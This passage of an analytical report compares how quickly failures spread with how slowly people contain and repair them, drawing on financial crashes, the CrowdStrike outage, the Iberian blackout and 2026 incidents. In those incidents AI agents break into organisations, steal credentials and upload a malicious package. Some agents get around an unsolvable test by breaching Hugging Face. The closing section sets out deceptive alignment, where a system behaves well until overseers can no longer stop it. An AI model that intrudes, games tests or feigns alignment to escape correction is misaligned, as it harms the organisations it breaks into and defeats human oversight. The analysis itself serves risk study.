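Anthropic notified the three organizations on July 27, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed anything either. Hugging Face's independent detection may therefore be unusual. Hugging Face is a technology company with its own AI monitoring, and hundreds of agents were attacking it at once. The Claude models' activity was much less conspicuous, and a small intrusion that takes some data and leaves everything working gives the victim little reason to investigate.

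Another incident gives a rare measurement of an automatic defense against an AI agent. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious software package to a public registry that programmers use. The registry's own security system removed it after about an hour, with no prompting from Anthropic. By then, 15 real computers had downloaded and run it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages for such threats. The model collected the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems. Removing the package limited its spread but couldn't undo the theft of the credentials.

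Responding to a suspicious package within an hour is excellent, and far better than taking 12 weeks, but an hour would be too slow to help against anything that spread as fast as Slammer.

Anthropic attributes the incidents mostly to operational mistakes and is somewhat reassured that its newest model stopped on its own once it concluded that its target was real. As the company says, three isolated cases are too few to establish a trend. In all three, no person was following the models closely enough to stop them. Staff at the UK AI Security Institute also took much longer to notice their agents' behavior that month than to stop it.

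### What stays slow

Digital attacks still meet friction, and most of what attackers try fails. Most of the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face campaign achieved nothing. In another of Anthropic's incidents, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one.

However, failed attempts delay a machine much less than a person. The July campaign averaged about 163 actions an hour. If an approach works once in a thousand attempts, an attacker at that rate can expect to succeed in about six hours. A person making one attempt every ten minutes would need about a week without sleep. Failed attempts can even help the attacker. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian's excerpt of Hugging Face's own timeline, describes how thousands of failures hid the few steps that worked. Each failed attempt also gives defenders a chance to detect the attacker, but only if they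 can distinguish it from other activity.

Well-defended systems delay attackers longer. After OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory in July, the agents' early attempts to reach the internet through it failed, and they needed just under two days to get back online. Regaining administrator access took them several failed attempts and more than a week. Repairing one service therefore gave the company about a week, which would have been enough if anyone had used it to check what the agents were doing.

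A strong barrier can also lead an attacker to look elsewhere. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and in OpenAI's tests no model had solved 198 of them, some of which may be impossible. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't solve the tasks looked for another way to pass the test, and some gained access to Hugging Face's systems.

Weak systems are much easier to break into. The Claude models got into companies' systems with basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords and services that required no password. An attacker targeting a particular bank may have to work for weeks, but one who will accept any victim can search until it finds a poorly secured organization.

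Some of the remaining obstacles are mundane. To upload its package, Mythos 5 needed an account, which required an email address, and most email providers required a phone number. It couldn't find a free number or raise the money to buy one, but it eventually found a provider that didn't require one. The phone requirement delayed Mythos 5 and might have stopped it if every provider had imposed it.

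The slowest part of an attack is often turning access into lasting harm. Stolen credentials become worthless once their owner replaces them, and a company can rebuild a machine that an intruder has controlled. To reach Hugging Face's users through altered code, the agents would have had to get a change accepted and released, and then people would have had to install it. Each step takes time and gives someone a chance to notice. But an owner can't take back copied information, and the agents copied private code within two days of getting in. The delay is also shorter when the system under attack already controls something valuable. An intruder with a company's source code still has to find a way to profit from it, but one who can send orders from the company's trading account can lose its money at once.

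## Financial markets

Shares, bank deposits and loans are entries in computer records. To sell a million shares, a trader's software sends an order to an exchange, whose computers can match it with a buyer in less than a thousandth of a second. Some friction remains. Most stock exchanges close at night, brokers limit how much their clients can borrow, and in the United States a seller normally receives the money one business day after the trade. But the payment delay doesn't slow a falling market, because it comes after the two sides have agreed on a price.

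Official investigations of three earlier failures indicate how quickly harm can grow in such a system. Two involved trading software that followed fixed rules, and in the third, people moved their own money, so none was a failure of modern AI. But they are evidence about the speed of markets and banks, which an AI agent would also use.

### The Flash Crash

On May 6, 2010, at 2:32 p.m. in New York, an investment firm began selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. According to a joint report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the firm's software was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold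 them to one another, which raised the volume and made the software sell faster. It finished in about 20 minutes. An earlier sale of the same number of contracts, in which people placed some of the orders by hand, had taken the firm more than five hours.

In the four and a half minutes before 2:45:28, the futures lost more than 5% of their value. A circuit breaker at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then halted trading in them for five seconds. During the pause, selling pressure eased somewhat and buyers returned, and prices soon began to recover. Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what is going wrong, so the pause could help only because the exchange had written the rule beforehand.

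It also covered only the futures. Many individual shares kept falling for several more minutes because firms that normally stand ready to buy them had withdrawn. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% away from the securities' values moments earlier. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices had recovered by about 3:00, and the exchanges later canceled those trades.

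The regulators took almost five months to publish their explanation. US prosecutors added another explanation in 2015, when they charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with manipulating the same futures and contributing to the crash. If the exchange had needed to understand the cause before acting, it would have acted years too late.

### Knight Capital

On August 1, 2012, the brokerage Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its software sent faulty orders for about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had installed new code on only seven of eight servers. The eighth still contained a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and instructions meant for the new code activated that old function. It kept sending orders because it had no working check for whether it had already bought or sold enough. While handling 212 customer orders, the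 system made over 4 million trades, or almost 1,500 a second.

Knight received a warning almost an hour and a half before the market opened at 9:30 and the losses began. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the firm hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them when they arrived. An early attempt at a repair then made matters worse because staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which started the old function on those servers as well.

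An automatic limit could have prevented nearly all of this. Knight had set a limit of $2 million on the account where the unwanted trades accumulated, but had not connected it to the system that sent the orders. By the end, the firm had mistakenly bought about $3.5 billion of some stocks and sold about $3.15 billion of others that it didn't own. If these positions had grown at a steady rate, they would have passed $2 million within the first second. An SEC rule already required brokers to have such controls.

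### The run on Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank held deposits for many technology companies and had put much of the money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On Wednesday, March 8, 2023, it announced that it had sold bonds at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed to raise new capital. On Thursday, customers withdrew about $42 billion. The bank expected them to ask for another $100 billion on Friday, and regulators closed it that morning. The actual and expected withdrawals together were about 85% of its deposits. Customers of Washington Mutual, which held a similar amount of deposits when it failed in 2008, withdrew $16.7 billion over ten days.

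The Federal Reserve's review attributes the speed of the failure partly to customers who were closely connected, shared their fears on social media and could move money immediately. Insurance covered only a small part of their deposits, so each had good reason to withdraw money before the others did.

The cause of the run had developed much more slowly. The bonds had been losing value for more than a year. The review found that the Fed's supervisors had failed to grasp how serious the bank's weaknesses were and had been slow to make it fix the ones they did identify. Officials had many months to address the weakness before the run, which left them only about a day to respond.

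The weekend then gave officials more time. By Sunday evening, the government had promised to protect all the bank's depositors, and the Federal Reserve had announced emergency loans for other banks. Customers of those banks couldn't easily move large sums in the meantime. But cryptocurrency markets stayed open, and USD Coin, a digital token meant to be worth one dollar, fell below 90 cents on Saturday after its issuer revealed it had $3.3 billion in the failed bank.

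### A model of a faster run

*Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2025) examines whether AI would make such runs more likely or only faster. In its model, each investor chooses once whether to run, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to stay. Running earns nothing. Staying costs *c*, such as the cost of financing a position, and earns *b* if there is no crisis. A crisis occurs if the share of investors who run reaches θ, which measures the resilience of the financial system. If θ is 0.4, a crisis occurs once 40% of investors have run.

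Nobody knows θ exactly. Each investor receives a slightly inaccurate signal of it and runs if the signal falls below a certain cutoff. An investor whose signal is exactly at the cutoff has no idea how many others will run, and treats every share between none and all as equally likely. The chance that fewer than θ will run is then simply θ, so staying pays *b* × θ − *c* on average. The investor is undecided when this equals zero, which gives the critical level of resilience:

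θ* = *c* / *b*

If resilience is below the threshold θ*, the run succeeds and there is a crisis. If staying costs 40% of what it can earn, θ* is 0.4.

Danielsson and Uthemann first suppose that AI estimates the state of the system more accurately than people do. This leaves θ* unchanged but makes investors act more alike, because fewer of them misjudge which side of θ* the system is on. Suppose signals can be wrong by up to 0.1 in either direction, and resilience is falling by 0.01 a day. Investors would go from all staying to all running over 20 days. If AI cut the largest error to 0.01, this would take two days.

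In the model's next case, AI systems at different firms rely on the same information because they have similar designs and the firms buy data from the same few suppliers, such as Bloomberg. When public information is accurate enough compared with what each investor knows privately, the model no longer has a single outcome. Under exactly the same conditions, investors may all stay or all run, depending on what each expects the others to do. This can happen without any communication between the AI systems.

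Speed enters the model last. AI investors always get out when they try, while human investors succeed only with probability *p*, because their orders can arrive too late. If a share μ of investors are AI, the critical level becomes

θ* = (*c* / *b*) × [(1 − μ) × *p* + μ]

The part in square brackets is the share of investors who would get out if everybody tried. As the number of AI investors rises, that share grows and the system has to be more resilient to survive. The table shows the critical level when *c*/*b* is 0.4.

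| Share of investors that are AI | If people get out 70% of the time | If people get out 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| A quarter | 0.31 | 0.385 |
| Half | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 |

In the middle column, a system with a resilience of 0.35 would survive if all its investors were human but fail if they were all AI. In the right-hand column, it would fail either way. AI's speed alone therefore adds little danger where people can already get out quickly, such as in markets where ordinary software places the orders.

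Danielsson and Uthemann's best-known claim is that crises that once took days or weeks could take minutes or hours. They don't derive this from the model, which doesn't measure time. In the model, greater speed only means a better chance of getting out, and the 20 days and two days in the example above follow from the assumed rate of decline. Danielsson and Uthemann support the claim with research on the Flash Crash, which is good evidence that some markets can move that fast but not that a whole banking crisis would.

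Two of Danielsson and Uthemann's assumptions also have opposite effects. More accurate private signals make a single outcome more likely, while heavier reliance on public information makes it less likely. They assume that the second effect is stronger for AI, which may be right, but only evidence from real trading systems could settle the question.

They expect AI to make markets calmer from day to day and crises more extreme. If so, a few quiet years would be poor evidence that AI trading is safe, and regulators would have fewer small failures to learn from. They also expect AI to perform worst in a crisis, because each crisis differs from the ones in its training data. By then, firms may already trust it with important decisions because it did well at routine ones.

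### The Bank of England's position

The Bank of England has become more worried as AI agents have improved. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of the committee that oversees Britain's financial stability, told members of parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in markets at that time (Les Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Their committee later accused the Bank and another regulator of a "wait-and-see approach". The Bank rejected that description and said it was running simulations to test, among other things, whether AI agents would herd, or all buy or sell together (Insurance Journal, *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System*, 2026).

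By June 2026 the Bank of England was considering new rules for agentic AI. In *Agents of change*, a speech to central bankers in Portugal, Breeden (2026), the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, said that expecting a person to be involved in every action an agent takes was "unlikely to be realistic". In a Reuters report, *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*, Seers described the speech as a potential shift, since the Bank had insisted for years that its existing rules were sufficient.

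If a person had spent ten seconds approving each of Knight Capital's 4 million trades, the work would have taken about 11,000 hours, or more than five years of full-time employment. A firm could ask people to approve a trading strategy instead, but an agent that can change its strategy in response to the market may soon be doing something nobody approved. Danielsson and Uthemann add that competition rewards firms that remove people from the process. In February 2026, Jakubowski reported in *BoE told ‘human-in-the-loop’ model is breaking down as AI scales* that firms had told the Bank of England they were struggling to maintain control with their usual methods as AI agents moved into core work.

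Breeden asked whether markets would need guardrails, similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, to limit or stop market-wide trading if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Unlike a circuit breaker, a kill switch cuts off a particular trader or system, and someone may have to decide to use it. Breeden raised the idea as a question for research and didn't commit the Bank of England to it, although Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* gave it prominence. The Bank is also working on simulations with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to find out which features of AI agents lead to herding.

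Hall returned to the subject on November 11 in a speech, *Principals and Agents* (Bank of England, *Speeches*). He warned that autonomous trading agents could collude, amplify price swings and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers, according to Jakubowski's *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress* (2026). Later that month, Hall's committee made a similar point in its regular assessment of financial stability. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that the committee examined what could happen when many agents react to similar information or deal with one another across institutions.

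Hall had proposed a different kind of limit two years earlier. In the speech *Monsters in the deep?* (2024), he said he thought trading programs based on neural networks might learn to profit by making a shock worse. Regulation Tomorrow (2024) summarizes his advice to test such programs alongside one another before release and constrain them with tightly monitored stop-loss limits, which make a trader cut a position once its losses reach a set amount. Such a limit would protect a single firm well, but if many firms hold the same shares and reach their limits together, they all have to sell at once, which pushes prices down further. That risk is a good reason to also consider limits on the whole market.

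### Pauses, reversals and rescues

Skeptics have a strong case in finance, where people have often contained fast failures. In a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor mention the Flash Crash as a failure that led to new trading restrictions. Within weeks of the crash, US regulators introduced pauses for individual stocks, and they later tightened the limits for the whole market. For most of the trading day, a 7% fall in the S&P 500 now stops US stock trading for 15 minutes. This happened four times in March 2020, as investors reacted to COVID-19, and the market reopened each time.

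The danger from AI agents is also mostly a forecast, and nobody has yet had to stop a market crash caused by modern ones. Breeden said in June that trading firms mainly used autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, though she thought this could change quickly.

But pauses don't always work. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that stopped stock trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and for the rest of the day after a 7% fall. On its fourth day, the market closed less than half an hour after it opened, and regulators suspended the rule that evening. Many observers thought the rule had encouraged investors to sell before trading stopped. Danielsson and Uthemann worry that AI will anticipate circuit breakers and avoid them by trading across several markets. A halt on one exchange would do little to stop a program that could sell something similar on another.

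People can sometimes reverse trades as well as pause trading. The exchanges canceled the most extreme trades of the Flash Crash, but after the Knight failure they canceled trades in only six stocks, because most prices had not moved far enough to qualify. The people on the other side of Knight's trades had traded in good faith, and reversing those trades would have moved the loss onto them. Knight survived that week because investors put in $400 million, and another trading firm took it over the next year.

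A central bank can also lend money or buy assets when everyone else is selling. In September 2022, British government bond prices fell sharply after the government announced large tax cuts, and pension funds had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices lower still. The Bank of England began buying bonds five days after the announcement, and prices recovered. Five days would have been far too slow for Silicon Valley Bank, which also hadn't arranged beforehand to borrow nearly as much from the Federal Reserve as it needed.

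Danielsson and Uthemann therefore propose that central banks commit in advance to lend automatically once a crisis passes a set point. AI investors would know that prices could fall only so far, so they would have less reason to join a run that is profitable only if prices fall further. Automatic lending would also cut the response time to almost nothing. However, firms might take bigger risks if they knew that help would arrive without anyone judging whether they deserved it. Partly for this reason, central banks generally prefer to decide case by case, and they would have to give up some of that control.

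### How far the tools carry over

These safeguards depend on features of finance that many other fields lack. An exchange can stop all the trading that passes through it, so one rule applies to everyone who trades there. During the attack in July 2026, OpenAI could stop its own agents and Hugging Face could block them from its own network, but neither company could see or stop the whole attack. Finance has the same problem when trading moves to cryptocurrencies, many of which have no single operator who can halt them.

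A market also produces a price every fraction of a second, and a sudden fall is an obvious trigger for a pause. It is harder to find a measurement for detecting an AI agent that is quietly copying files or giving slightly wrong medical advice. But a limit on how much an agent can spend in an hour, or how many new computers it can contact, would work much like the limit that Knight failed to connect. A company can set such limits without waiting for an industry or government to agree.

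An exchange can set a low threshold for pausing trading because traders lose almost nothing if a five-second pause turns out to be unnecessary. A hospital that shuts down its records system every time something looks strange will delay treatment, so its managers will probably set a higher threshold and accept a later response. Deliberate delays in other fields involve the same trade-off between unnecessary interruptions and late responses.

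Of the safeguards used in financial markets, reversing transactions is the hardest to apply elsewhere. An exchange can cancel a trade because it knows both parties and has moved only money and shares, which it can move back. A bank can sometimes recover a mistaken payment if the recipient hasn't already spent it or sent it abroad. But nobody can recall a stolen file from everyone who has copied it. Central bank lending can't replace a burned-out transformer, and although money can pay for repairs to physical equipment, they still take time. A grid operator also can't stop the electricity for 15 minutes to assess a problem, because that would itself be a blackout.

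## Automated infrastructure and the slowness of repair

After a trading halt, the shares and the money are still there, and trading can resume as soon as the exchange reopens. But someone has to restart a crashed computer or a power station that has disconnected from the grid. People have to travel, look up passwords, test each fix and restart equipment in the right order, so friction slows the repair a lot, even though it may have done almost nothing to slow the failure.

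### One faulty file

CrowdStrike makes software that watches computers for intruders. At 04:09 UTC on Friday, July 19, 2024, it sent its customers' Windows machines a file of new settings for collecting data on possible attack techniques, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A fault in the file made the software read memory outside its permitted range, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, 78 minutes later. By then more than eight million machines had crashed, according to Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update*. The Stack puts the number at over 8.5 million, an average of about 109,000 a minute.

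Seventy-eight minutes is a fast response for a company that had to notice the crashes, find the cause and reverse the change. But withdrawing the file helped only the machines that hadn't yet loaded it. The others restarted, loaded it again and crashed again. Some stayed online long enough between crashes to download the corrected version. For the rest, CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* provided a workaround, which required someone to start each machine in a recovery mode, delete the file and restart. If the disk was encrypted, they usually also needed a 48-digit key, and some companies kept their keys on servers that had also crashed.

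If this took 15 minutes per machine, fixing 8.5 million machines would take about 2.1 million hours, or more than a thousand years of full-time work for one person. Many technicians worked at once, so a large share of the machines were running again within hours. But it took until the evening of July 29 for about 99% of the usual number to be online, according to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024). Recovery to that level took roughly 200 times as long as the company had taken to withdraw the file.

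The file spread quickly because CrowdStrike wanted such files to. A security company has good reason to remove delays, since it tries to reach every customer before an attacker does. The Stack reports that CrowdStrike relied on an automatic validator to approve these files and didn't first test them on working machines. The company has since promised more testing and more customer control over updates.

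### Ninety seconds in Spain and Portugal

At 12:33 on April 28, 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all electricity. ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, asked 49 experts to investigate, and its *28 April 2025 Blackout* summarizes their final report. They concluded that many factors had combined, including unstable swings in the grid, power stations that disconnected one after another, and weak voltage control. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) quote the phrase "perfect storm of multiple factors".

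Voltage is roughly the electrical pressure in the lines, and equipment can burn out if it rises too high. Generators therefore disconnect automatically above a set limit. But many generators also help hold the voltage down, so when one disconnects, the voltage may rise further and push the next one past its limit. The experts' earlier factual report, from October 2025, gives the sequence:

| Local time | Event |
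|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | The grid swings twice, and operators calm it with measures that also raise the voltage |
| 12:32:00 | Voltage starts to climb, and small wind and solar generators disconnect |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, the first large loss of supply |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, and others follow within two seconds |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe, and automatic systems start cutting off customers |
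| 12:33:21 | Protective devices disconnect the main lines to France |
| 12:33:24 | The collapse is complete |

Operators had about half an hour of warning and acted on it, but the steps they took against one problem made another worse. After the first large loss they had 27 seconds, which is hardly enough time to read an alarm and pick up a phone.

Only automatic protections could act in that time, with mixed results. The generators' protections saved the generators but spread the failure. According to World Game Workshop's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout*, manufacturers' data also showed that many small solar installations had disconnected because of high voltage, even though the voltage on the main transmission network could still be within acceptable limits. Cutting off customers is a standard remedy when a grid has too little power,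 but it tends to raise the voltage, which was already too high. The devices on the French border worked well. A small area of southwest France was disrupted very briefly, and the rest of Europe had no significant disturbance.

After a cascade of about 90 seconds blacked out Portugal and Spain, it took 12 hours to restore power in Portugal and 16 in Spain, Digital Substation reports. Most power stations need electricity for their pumps and controls before they can start, so engineers began with hydroelectric plants, some of which can start without outside power, and with electricity from France and Morocco. ACER's *Expert panel to investigate blackout in Portugal and Spain* (2025) credits those imports with helping the recovery. Engineers had to energize one stretch of line at a time and connect just enough customers to match the available power. If they had moved too fast, the restored sections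 could have collapsed again.

Recovery took sixteen hours, 640 times as long as the cascade, but it could have taken far longer. The protections that helped cause the blackout also disconnected the generators before the voltage could wreck them, so engineers mostly had to restart equipment instead of replacing it. A large transformer can take two years or more to arrive.

### What AI control would change

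AI caused neither event. People at CrowdStrike wrote the faulty settings, and the devices that disconnected the Spanish generators followed fixed rules. Both are evidence about the infrastructure that AI systems would operate and how long people take to restore it.

Before 12:32, an AI system reading thousands of sensors at once could have warned Spain's grid operators that calming the swings would raise the voltage, and it might have found a better option. The experts recommend monitoring the grid's behavior more closely. An AI controller could also have acted in the last 27 seconds, when a person couldn't.

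The danger comes from giving one controller authority over many sites. A protective device at a solar plant can disconnect only that plant. An AI system that could adjust every plant in the country might make the same mistake everywhere at once, and a mistake at 12:33:16 would have left people eight seconds to overrule it. Thousands of separate controllers would pose a similar risk if they all ran the same model and misread the same signal. Fixed limits in each plant's own equipment would still work in that case, so the operator would need to keep them outside the AI system's control.

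AI could change how often such software failures happen. Suppose one update in 10,000 contains a fault as bad as CrowdStrike's. A supplier that releases ten updates a day would expect one such failure about every 1,000 days. If AI helped it release 100 a day with the same fault rate, it would expect one every 100 days, and if each took ten days to repair, customers would be recovering for a tenth of the year. AI could also lower the fault rate by testing updates better, but the rate would have to fall to one in 100,000 to keep failures as rare as before.

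### Known flaws, unpatched machines

Repair can also be too slow to prevent damage in the first place. When someone discovers a security flaw in a program, its developers write an update, called a patch, that removes the flaw. Every organization that runs the program then has to install the patch before an attacker exploits the flaw.

Attackers now exploit software flaws much sooner than they used to. In 2018, they first exploited a flaw 63 days after its patch came out, on average, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. By 2024, the average was one day before the patch. Kutscher (2026), of the Google-owned security company Mandiant, estimates in *M-Trends 2026* that it was seven days before the patch in 2025. The average covers only flaws that attackers used, and those they found first can make it negative, so it doesn't mean that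 a typical flaw is attacked before its patch exists. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that AI is also shortening the time attackers need to exploit known flaws, from months to hours. Such flaws were the entry point for 31% of the breaches Verizon studied, more than stolen passwords for the first time in 19 years.

Organizations have become slower to patch flaws that attackers are known to be using. The median time rose from 32 days to 43 in Verizon's data, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. runZero quotes Verizon's finding that organizations at their best fix only 30% to 40% of these flaws in the first week.

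In *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, Abbasi (2026) gives the most likely reason. Abbasi's company, Qualys, gave Verizon more than a billion patching records, which count each copy of a flaw on a machine separately. The number of copies grew from 68.7 million to 527.3 million in four years. Organizations fixed more of them in 2025 than in any earlier year, but 35% were still open after 28 days, up from 27% the year before. Qualys sells tools for this work, so it has an interest in saying that people can't keep up by hand. But Verizon's lead author, Alex Pinto, also told an audience that patching faster was "impossible" at such volumes.

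A small increase in the number of flaws can cause a long delay. Suppose a company can fix 100 flaws a week and 100 arrive. If AI raises arrivals to 150, the backlog grows by 50 a week and reaches 2,600 after a year. A flaw added to the end of that backlog will wait 26 weeks, even though the staff work as fast as before. This increase is realistic: CIS's *Security Stagflation* cites Verizon's finding that the median organization faced about 50% more critical flaws than a year earlier. Companies can shorten the wait for the worst flaws by fixing them first, which works as long as they can tell which ones attackers will choose.

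These figures describe 2025, before the latest AI models. Kutscher doesn't consider that year's breaches a direct result of AI, and traces most of them to ordinary human and organizational failures. So the backlog formed before AI began finding flaws in bulk. The Center for Internet Security (CIS) reports that excess demand has since forced some flaw-reporting programs to close, including one for cURL, a tool built into a wide range of devices.

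### The PHP emergency

In October 2026, AI-assisted researchers disclosed two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of the websites whose server language is known. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reports that the flaws could let an attacker take control of a website's server without a password, and that nobody had noticed them for more than a decade. A group led by OpenAI had worked on them for two months before the patches came out on October 21.

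The flaws didn't stay secret until they were patched. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dates the first attempts to use them to October 17. OpenAI said that, to its knowledge, AI had found the flaws before attackers did. That is consistent with the early attempts, because its group had already known about the flaws for weeks, and attackers could have learned of them through a leak or found them independently.

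Many organizations contained the danger before repairing their software. ABC News' *Rush is on to patch AI-discovered software vulnerability* (2026) reports that the FBI advised website operators who couldn't patch at once to go offline, and that governments in several countries shut down some services. Other organizations put a filter in front of their servers to block suspicious requests. CrowdSec's *PHP2Shell in the Wild* (2026) describes one that went live 3 hours and 47 minutes before the official patch and blocked its first attack 24 minutes later. Both measures take far less time than testing and installing a patch, but visitors can't use a website while it is offline.

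Millions of attempts to exploit the flaws followed, but German, Dutch and Japanese officials said on October 22 that none had succeeded, according to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*. After five days, CrowdSec had seen no mass exploitation, because no public method of attack worked reliably on a standard installation. The flaws were hard to exploit, and this friction favored the defenders. If they had been easy to exploit, the four days between the first attempts and the patch would have been very dangerous.

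Some servers will stay vulnerable much longer. Censys' *PHP2Shell Exposure Tracker* notes that PHP versions 8.1 and older will get no official patch. Owners of servers running those versions have to either find an unofficial fix or move to a newer version, which can mean rewriting old code.

### The cost of hurrying

On November 17, an internal network that the US National Security Agency (NSA) uses for classified information went offline. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the outage on the patching that followed the PHP alert, saying the work had caused some systems to "not come back up" (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*, Associated Press). The agency said the network had failed during scheduled routine maintenance. The explanations are compatible if the maintenance included the patches.

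The outage came 27 days after the patches, which is slow for an emergency but faster than the 43-day median. Agencies normally keep classified networks separate from the public internet, so outside attackers would probably have had trouble reaching this one. If Clayton is right, the repair did more visible harm there than the flaw had.

Testing a patch before installing it reduces the risk of an outage but leaves the flaw open in the meantime. Suppose a company needs five days to test a patch, and installing it untested carries a 5% chance of an outage that would cost $1 million. Skipping the test costs $50,000 on average. If a break-in would cost $10 million and has a 0.05% chance of happening each day, waiting five days costs about $25,000 on average, and the company should test. If AI helps attackers and the daily chance rises to 0.2%, waiting costs about $100,000, and the company should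 install the patch at once. Faster attackers can therefore cause more outages even if they never break in, because companies have more reason to install patches untested.

The NSA outage was one of several that month, and they shouldn't all be blamed on AI or hurried patching. Grantham-Philips and colleagues report that Microsoft's email and office services failed on November 11, a network fault grounded flights across the United States for more than four hours on November 13, and a software bug delayed payments at JPMorgan Chase on November 16. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack was involved, and Microsoft said AI hadn't caused its outage.

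Microsoft's case also complicates the advice to go slowly. The company traced the problem partly to a hidden defect in a network fix that it had begun installing over the summer. A rollout that lasts months gives people time to notice a fault only if the fault has visible effects during the rollout.

### Frictions that protect

A defender of the friction argument can reply that infrastructure also has many obstacles to failure. People still operate much of it by hand, parts of it are physically separate, equipment varies from site to site, and trained people are often nearby.

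In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine and cut off power to about 225,000 customers. Crews drove to the substations and closed the switches by hand, restoring power within about six hours. The attackers had also damaged equipment that the companies used to operate substations remotely. Replacing it took much longer, but customers had power in the meantime. Crews could restore power by hand because the switches still had handles and the companies still had people who knew how to use them.

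Most of Europe escaped the Iberian blackout because the peninsula's grid separated from the rest of the continent's. The separation also cut Spain off from outside help when it needed it most, although the links to France and Morocco became useful again within hours. Those links could help only because France and Morocco still had power. If the failure had crossed the border, engineers in both countries would have been competing for the same scarce supplies.

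Variety in operating systems also limited the CrowdStrike failure, which affected only Windows machines that were on during those 78 minutes. But variety makes repair harder. James Sullivan of the Royal United Services Institute told the Associated Press that some websites stayed offline in October partly because different systems needed different patches, and each patch needed testing.

Some services can also stop safely. When the US aviation network failed in November, officials kept planes on the ground, which was expensive but gave engineers time to work on the problem. A hospital ward or a water treatment plant can't shut down as easily.

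Deliberate attackers are the greatest threat to these protections, because they can attack the means of repair as well as the service. Kutscher reports that ransomware attackers now also target backups and the systems that control who can log in. The victim then has to pay or rebuild from nothing. The protective frictions are much more dependable against accidents, which aren't directed at the means of repair.

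### Containment and repair compared

| Case | Time to contain | Time to repair |
|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike update, 2024 | 78 minutes | Hours for many machines, more than 10 days for about 99% |
| Iberian blackout, 2025 | About 90 seconds, by automatic devices at the French border | 12 hours in Portugal, 16 in Spain |
| PHP flaws, 2026 | Hours, where operators took sites offline or installed filters | Hours to weeks, with no official patch for the oldest versions |
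| Other flaws that attackers are known to use, 2025 data | Hours, if the owner can disconnect the system | A median of 43 days |

Containment was fast when a single action was enough, such as withdrawing one file or disconnecting a few lines, but repair was slow because somebody had to do it at every affected site, often in a fixed order. AI can speed up parts of this work, for example by writing and testing patches, but it can't delete a file from a machine that won't stay online, and it can't yet travel to a substation to do the repair.

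How much slow repair matters depends on how long people can manage without the service. A hospital with two days of generator fuel can get through a 16-hour blackout, but a ten-day blackout would exhaust its fuel unless someone could deliver more. Without a delivery, the point of no return comes two days after the power fails, and stopping the cascade at the border does not postpone it.

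## Slow harms that go uncorrected

A blackout is obvious within seconds, so a hospital knows at once how long its fuel will last. Many slower failures have no such obvious sign. Suppose one harm takes ten years to become irreversible and another takes one year. If people notice the slow harm after nine and a half years, they have six months left to respond, whereas noticing the fast one after a month leaves them eleven months. A response that takes eight months would stop the fast harm but not the slow one.

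The argument from friction assumes that people will notice a slow failure early, while they can still do without the failing system. But an AI system might hide the failure, or people might depend on it too heavily to stop using it.

### Good behavior as a disguise

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI system cooperates while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough to win. In 2019, Evan Hubinger and colleagues explained how training might produce such a system, which they called deceptive alignment. Developers who reward good behavior can't easily tell a system that shares their aims from one that behaves well to avoid correction. In 2022, Richard Ngo and colleagues made a similar case about modern training methods.

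The argument has four premises:

1. Training leaves an AI system with an aim that its developers didn't intend and that reaches beyond its current task.
2. The system can work out that people will retrain it or shut it down if it pursues that aim openly.
3. It can tell when they are no longer able to stop it.
4. Until then, people have no other way to discover the aim.

If all four hold, the system's best strategy is to behave well for now. People may spend years giving it accounts, machinery and authority. When it finally acts, people detect the problem at almost the same time as it becomes irreversible, so the response window is close to zero however long the buildup took. Friction lengthens the buildup but doesn't make it look more suspicious.

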